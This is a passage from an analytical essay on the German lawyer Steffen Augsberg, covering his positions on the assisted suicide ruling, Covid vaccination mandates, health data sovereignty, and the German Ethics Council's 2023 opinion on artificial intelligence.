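Augsberg thought the reasoning was inconsistent. The judges had accepted as plausible the legislators' assumption that organised assistance could endanger autonomy, and expert witnesses had largely supported it. But the judges barely considered this danger when they weighed the ban against the right. He suspected that they had combined incompatible elements to secure a broad majority on the bench.

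He also objected to the judges' phrase "autonomous self-determination", in which the adjective is redundant. His title, "heteronomous determination by others", mocks it with an equally redundant phrase. More seriously, he denied that the ban had largely emptied the right of content, since suicide and occasional assistance both remained legal. The court had already addressed this point by considering the legal position as a whole, including other obstacles to finding help. Augsberg replied that this did not explain why the remedy should come from organisations whose conduct the judges viewed critically. He also noted that around 10,000 people a year take their own lives in Germany, which shows that suicide is possible without organised help but does not show how those people died.

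His main concern was the task the court left to parliament. The judges allowed legislators to regulate assisted suicide but required them to preserve real access to it. Augsberg feared that legislators could do both only with weak safeguards, which would give the public a false impression of effective state control. He also foresaw problems if doctors refused to take part or if healthy people asked for help. He thought that if real access mattered as much as the judges claimed, they should have required a basic service throughout the country. Instead, they concluded that no one has a duty to assist.

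He thought the judges had overreached after an unusually intensive and participatory legislative process, and he connected the judgment with the longing for truth and unity that he criticises in his theory of democracy. But a court that enforces fundamental rights will sometimes have to overrule such a process, because even a law that parliament has made carefully can infringe a right.

A year later, in *Legislative Folgeprobleme der Suizidentscheidung*, Augsberg (2021) saw more room for legislators and argued against reading the judgment simply as a far-reaching liberalisation. He pointed to its emphasis on human dignity and to its long account of what makes a decision free and responsible. The second point is stronger, because if a free decision requires information and the absence of pressure, a law that checks for them serves the right it regulates. The point about dignity supports him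 less. In the 2020 issue of *vorgänge*, the constitutional lawyer Rosemarie Will had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same passages. She argued that legislators must follow the dying person's own decision because only then is a dignified death possible.

Parliament has found the task as hard as he predicted. In July 2023 the Bundestag voted on two rival bills and rejected both.

### Immunity certificates and compulsory vaccination

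In 2020 the federal health minister asked the Council to examine immunity certificates, which would show that a person had recovered from Covid-19 and was presumably immune. That September its members unanimously advised against introducing them at the time, because too little was known about immunity. If reliable proof of immunity became available, half the members would have allowed certificates step by step and for limited purposes, while the other half would still have rejected them.

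In November 2020, and again in February 2021, the Council ruled out an undifferentiated general duty to be vaccinated against Covid-19. On 2 December 2021, with hospitals under strain and about 70 percent of the population vaccinated, the federal government and the heads of the state governments asked it to reconsider the question in less than three weeks.

The German Ethics Council's *Ethical Orientation on the Issue of General Mandatory Vaccination*, an ad hoc recommendation dated 22 December 2021, applies the constitutional test of proportionality. A measure must pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, interfere with rights no more than equally effective alternatives would, and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. The Council held that protecting the unvaccinated from themselves was not a legitimate aim, citing the assisted suicide judgment on respect for a person's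 own will. It also thought that increasing the vaccination rate would probably not be a legitimate aim in itself. Legislators would have to show how a higher rate protects other people.

Twenty of the 24 members voted to extend compulsory vaccination beyond staff in health and care institutions, and four voted against. Seven of the 20 wanted a duty only for adults at particular risk, such as the elderly and people with certain existing illnesses. They argued that the state must use the least restrictive measure that would work, and that more than three million people over 60 were still unvaccinated. These were the people most likely to need intensive care and to benefit from the vaccine themselves.

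The other 13 wanted to include every adult who could be vaccinated. They expected a step-by-step approach to lag behind each new wave and lead to further restrictions, which would hit children and young adults especially hard. They also thought it would be difficult to define risk groups fairly. Their case depended more on vaccination reducing transmission, which the new Omicron variant was already making uncertain. The Council published the vote count but not how each member voted.

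### The bill of 2022

Augsberg gave his own view a few months later at an event of the Hessian medical chamber, when the Bundestag was considering a bill to make vaccination compulsory for all adults. According to the Hessisches Ärzteblatt (2022), the chamber's journal, he found it unclear what the law was supposed to achieve. People had originally assumed that vaccination would sharply reduce infectiousness, but the virus had changed. He considered vaccination important for people at higher risk, because it protected well against severe illness, but he opposed a duty for the whole adult population. This resembles the reasoning of the seven, but he did not call for a duty for the risk groups either, so it is unclear from these remarks how he had voted in December.

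He also wanted open discussion of side effects, with rational answers even to far-fetched claims, because he did not think that rebuking critics would build trust. He saw the bill as an attempt to find the one correct solution that would end the pandemic. He thought people would instead have to learn to live with the virus and make its risks manageable.

Another speaker that evening, the historian Malte Thießen, gave evidence for voluntary programmes. A voluntary diphtheria campaign had achieved vaccination rates of 92 to 98 percent, while compulsory smallpox vaccination in the same period reached only 70 to 80 percent. However, these are different diseases, and the smallpox rate might have been even lower if vaccination had been voluntary.

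On 26 March the chamber's own delegates called for a temporary general duty to prove vaccination, since only 58 percent of the population had received two doses and a booster. They conceded that vaccinated people could still catch the virus, but said such people fell severely ill less often, needed hospital care far less and suffered less from long Covid. The delegates feared that a new variant would overload hospitals in the autumn and bring back restrictions on daily life. Preventing this gives the law the clear aim that Augsberg had found lacking. But the delegates also said that high vaccination rates mattered especially among older people, which makes it harder to explain why a healthy 25-year-old should fall under the same duty.

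Augsberg also objected to the parties releasing their Bundestag members from the usual discipline for the vote. He called this an implicit devaluation of parliamentary procedure, because it suggests that members follow their consciences only on special occasions and that ordinary votes along party lines are worth less. Yet the Bundestag had also voted freely on section 217 in 2015, and Augsberg had praised that process when the Constitutional Court overturned its result. In April 2022, in a free vote, the Bundestag rejected a compromise bill that would have limited compulsory vaccination at first to people aged 60 and over.

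## Data, artificial intelligence and work after the Council, 2020 to 2026

Many of the tools that the Council recommended in its 2017 opinion on big data hardly existed in medical practice. Augsberg returned to them in two books, both titled *Datensouveränität* ("data sovereignty"). He wrote the first, a short work on health care (Springer, 2021), with four co-authors, among them the former Council chair Peter Dabrock. He edited the second, a collection of essays (Campus, August 2022), with the Darmstadt philosopher Petra Gehring. The collection came out of a project group that the two led at ZEVEDI, a centre for responsible digitalisation funded by the state of Hesse. According to ZEVEDI, the group ran from November 2020 to December 2021. The first book does not credit its parts to individual authors, so Augsberg's own position is clearest in the chapter he wrote for the second.

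### Controlling what others infer

*Datensouveränität* (Hummel, Braun and colleagues, 2021) describes existing data protection law as "input-oriented", meaning that it sets conditions before processing begins, based on the data's purpose, their sensitivity and whether they relate to an identifiable person. The Council had already found weaknesses in all three criteria. The book adds a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who showed in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87 percent of people in the United States.

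Anonymous data can also cause problems even if nobody is ever identified. Researchers may discover in such data that people who move about a city in a certain way often develop a certain illness. If an insurer later assigns a woman to that group, the pattern affects her. Asking for consent when data are collected cannot protect her, because her own data may have played no part in finding the pattern.

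The co-authors therefore want people to have some control over the output, meaning the conclusions that others draw about them and the consequences. They propose that data protection law should cover statistical patterns themselves, at the latest when somebody applies them to a person. They also discuss a right to reasonable inferences, under which companies would have to justify such conclusions. Companies may object that their methods are trade secrets, and few people would understand a full technical account anyway. The book therefore proposes "counterfactual explanations", which tell people what different circumstances would have changed their result. For example, a patient whom a program rejects for a treatment might learn that it would have accepted her if her blood pressure had been lower.

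Such explanations are only as reliable as the company that gives them. At a Council hearing recorded in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist in Tübingen, warned that automatic explanations always simplify and that companies can manipulate them. She thought it more useful to require proper testing before anyone uses a system, much as passengers rely on inspectors to check aircraft engines. A counterfactual explanation can help a patient who trusts the hospital, but it would be poor evidence in a lawsuit against the hospital.

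### Consent that continues

The book's main instrument is "dynamic consent", which turns the Council's "cascading" consent into a lasting relationship between researchers and participants. Through a technical platform, participants learn who finances a database and with whom it shares data. They can then approve individual projects, a whole category of research or, in some areas, give blanket permission. They can also combine these options and change their choices later. The authors admit that this does not solve every problem, and that strict consent requirements can leave researchers with too little data or an unrepresentative sample.

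Hummel and colleagues see no need to tie data donation to consent without a narrow purpose, as the 2017 opinion had done. On their account, a donor could give access for a limited time and a specific purpose, stay informed about how researchers use the data, and withdraw the data. This is close to the limited donation that Christiane Fischer had accepted in her dissenting vote, but it makes donation less attractive to researchers.

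Few people would want to manage all this themselves, so the book also develops the idea of data trustees. A trustee could carry out a person's stated preferences, suggest projects that go beyond them, or decide in the person's place. It could also exploit data commercially on behalf of many people, as a collecting society does for writers. Giving a trustee the power to decide for someone else is difficult under German law, because the rules on representation apply to legal transactions such as contracts, whereas lawyers traditionally treat consent to data processing as permission to interfere with a right. The authors argue that dynamic consent, which involves continuing cooperation, looks more like a transaction, but they still recommend a statutory basis for trustees.

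### Property, the body and a common resource

In his chapter in *Datensouveränität* (Augsberg and Gehring 2022), Augsberg compares three ways of regulating data. Traditional data protection does not make people the legal owners of their data, but it resembles ownership because it lets them exclude others. He models data sovereignty on the human body. People make decisions about their bodies but also depend on them and on other people, and nobody is entirely their own master. Control over data is likewise a matter of degree, and people have to negotiate it.

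The third approach comes from the European Union's Data Governance Act, which treats data as a social and economic resource and aims to make more of it available. The Act regulates intermediaries, which may charge for passing data on but may not exploit it for their own purposes. It also regulates organisations that collect data people give for the common good, a practice called "data altruism" in the Act.

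Augsberg argues that the three approaches can complement one another. His main example is data donation, which is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation but lets people exercise their freedom and gives researchers material. He does not think it generally violates current law, because the General Data Protection Regulation grants research privileges, and he rejects any reading that reduces people to passive objects of protection. In 2017 the Council had proposed data sovereignty as the guiding idea for reform. Five years later Augsberg still favoured it, but he thought the other approaches should remain alongside it.

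Data protection authorities had been suspicious of the term "data sovereignty" from the start. In 2017 their joint conference called it a political slogan and warned legislators not to use it to soften the rule that processing personal data is forbidden unless the law allows it. Gehring's essay in the volume helps explain why. A year earlier the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs had promoted data sovereignty in a strategy paper, declaring that avoiding data collection could no longer be the guiding principle. Augsberg answered, as he had in December 2017, that data sovereignty should preserve the basic aims of data protection.

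In their introduction, Augsberg and Gehring go further and defend the term's vagueness. "Ownership" has fixed legal consequences, whereas a term with no settled meaning leaves room to adapt the rules and encourages citizens to debate them. They want people to be able to attach conditions to the use of their data, and they welcome data cooperatives, in which people manage data together. But the vagueness also allowed a ministry to present weaker limits on data collection as a gain for citizens.

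Another contributor, Tim Eckes, criticises the Council's concept from the standpoint of democratic theory. He finds that in its 2017 opinion the Council discusses the collective side of data but leaves sovereignty with the individual, and hardly mentions democracy. In his view this invites experts to decide what justice requires in data policy. The objection is awkward for Augsberg, who had himself criticised the hope that science can supply correct answers to political questions. He and Gehring partly meet it in their introduction, where they call for new ways for groups to control data.

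### Augsberg on algorithms and prediction

In his chapter, Augsberg also comments briefly on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). He asks whether people can still claim autonomy, and hold someone responsible, when a decision rests on an algorithm. He raises the problem that people who measure themselves with smartphones and watches create the means for others to steer them.

His most original question concerns a society that he calls, at least in part, deliberately ignorant. He asks what happens to its basic assumptions if AI makes predictions so precise that familiar ideas of certainty and uncertainty seem outdated. Germany's statutory health insurance is a good example because it largely disregards individual risk. As long as nobody can predict who will fall ill, insurers give up little useful knowledge by doing this. Once a program can predict it, keeping the system means deciding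 not to use that knowledge, and healthy people may ask why they should go on paying for the sick.

Augsberg does not answer the question in the chapter, but he thinks that better estimates of risk open new ways of shaping the future and that new predictive methods can usefully supplement established procedures without replacing them entirely. He sees the same tension between AI and data protection law that the Council had found with big data. In his view, problems that technology creates also need solutions informed by technology, so regulators must draw on the expertise of the companies and researchers who use the data.

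### What legislators adopted

By 2023 the debate was moving away from consent. At a Council forum documented in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Patientenorientierte Datennutzung* (2023), Ursula Klingmüller, a member of the 2017 working group, reported that many seriously ill patients wanted an opt-out system. Such a system would let researchers use a patient's data unless the patient objected. The kidney specialist Tobias Huber proposed one for all hospital patients, with names replaced by codes. He doubted that consent is always voluntary when patients sign on admission, hoping for good treatment, and noted that Covid patients in intensive care often could not consent at all. Hummel and colleagues had preferred to keep consent as the main basis, on grounds of fundamental rights.

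Germany's Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, largely adopted the opt-out approach. Hospitals may use their own patients' data for research without asking each patient, and data from electronic patient records can go to a national research centre unless the patient objects. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will extend this kind of use across the EU, mostly from 2029. Public bodies will grant access for permitted purposes, researchers will have to work in secure computing environments, and people will be able to opt out.

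Both laws are meant to open health data to research under public control, as the Council wanted. The European regulation also forbids using the data to set insurance premiums or target advertising. This addresses the Council's worry about penalties for the unhealthy and shifts some protection from the collection of data to its later use. But neither law relies mainly on data donation or dynamic consent. Citizens mostly get a right to refuse, which is less than the power to set conditions that Augsberg and Gehring wanted them to have.

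### The Council's test for artificial intelligence

Augsberg was still a member when the Council published its opinion on AI on 20 March 2023. The President of the Bundestag had requested it in October 2020. The philosophers Judith Simon and Julian Nida-Rümelin presented it for the working group, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023). Nobody at the press conference credited any part of the text to Augsberg, and the views in it are the Council's and can't be taken as evidence of his own.

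The Council's test is that AI must extend people's development, their authorship of their own actions and the options open to them, and must not diminish any of these. AI must also not replace human beings, though it may take over individual tasks. Nida-Rümelin accepted that software can take over vocabulary practice or arithmetic from teachers, as long as it does not damage the relationship between teacher and pupil. Applying the test means asking which tasks people are handing over and whose options grow or shrink as a result, since a gain for one person may be a loss for another.

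The ban on replacement rests on an account of action. The German Ethics Council's official English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), reserves "action" for purposive, intentional and controlled behaviour. The Council holds that machines have no intentions of their own, so they cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, and people cannot pass theirs on to a machine. Alena Buyx, the chair, asked whether future machines could act intentionally in the full sense and answered with a flat "no". *Humans and Machines* is more cautious in places. It says that AI systems "to date, at least" lack understanding and intention, and it reports fierce debate about whether machines could simulate the components of practical reason. The practical rule does not depend on settling this debate, because a hospital can be held responsible for its software in either case.

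In medicine, the Council welcomed AI for searching large databases, predicting the course of diseases and helping to diagnose breast and prostate cancer. But if doctors rely on a program to mark suspicious spots on scans and stop learning to read scans themselves, they lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. The Council therefore wanted safeguards against this "deskilling". It also wanted all relevant patient groups to have access to AI that demonstrably outperforms conventional treatment.

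The Council rejected the complete replacement of doctors, even where staff are scarce. Psychotherapy is one of the few fields where such replacement already seems conceivable. But a patient on a long waiting list may be choosing between a program and no help at all. The program might well extend her options, and the two parts of the test then conflict. The Council's position is stronger as a warning to health ministries, which might otherwise use software as an excuse not to train therapists.

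The Council also looked at software that supports authorities' decisions in welfare and policing. It found no proof that such systems necessarily improve decisions, though authorities hope they will make them faster and better. Programs trained on past decisions can also repeat old injustices while appearing neutral. Luxburg had described a job centre's plan to sort unemployed people by how easy they would be to place in jobs. Women had often worked part-time, so a program that learned from old records would probably reproduce that disadvantage.

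Simon pointed out that better data cannot remove uncertainty about an individual. Even if software gives a 99 percent probability that someone will commit a crime, nobody can know whether that person belongs to the remaining one percent. A welfare office faces a similar problem when it assesses what a particular family needs, and the Council feared that concern for costs or risk would gradually replace this individual assessment.

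The Council demanded strict and binding standards of accuracy, non-discrimination and traceability, open to outside review, especially for decisions with serious consequences. Luxburg's evidence shows that this demand leaves much undecided, because several definitions of fairness provably exclude one another. In the American COMPAS system, which estimates whether defendants will reoffend, a given score meant the same for Black and white defendants, but by another measure of fairness the system put Black defendants at a disadvantage. Somebody must choose which definition to apply, and Luxburg insisted that it should not be engineers. She also doubted that keeping a judge in charge solves the problem, since a busy judge may just follow the score.

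These are partly questions for public lawyers, but the Council chose not to focus on the law in this opinion. It largely left open who should set the standard of fairness and whether parliament must do so by statute.

### After the Council

When Augsberg left the Council in April 2024, he was already on the scientific advisory board of the Federal Centre for Health Education. The centre ran public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination, addiction and organ donation, and became part of a new Federal Institute of Public Health in 2025.

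His teaching returned to democracy in 2026. The Universität Gießen's *Verfassungsvoraussetzungen und Schutz der Verfassung* announces a seminar that he and his brother Ino scheduled for 29 June to 1 July at a study centre on the Baltic coast. It starts from the constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's famous dictum that the liberal state depends on preconditions it cannot guarantee. Under Germany's idea of "militant democracy" (wehrhafte Demokratie), the law is meant to protect such preconditions, for example by allowing the Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order.

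One question in the announcement is whether a constitution may be free partly because it cannot secure itself completely. If so, some attempts at defence would amount to "suicide for fear of death". Defending the constitution too little is just as real a danger, because a party that wins power and abolishes fair elections leaves no freedom to preserve. The proposed topics include the difference between extremism and populism, the requirements for acting against parties, and whether the state may enlist private organisations to protect the constitution. With the last topic, Augsberg returns to the problem of his doctoral thesis, because a state that pays private groups to defend democracy must also decide who may take part and who supervises them.
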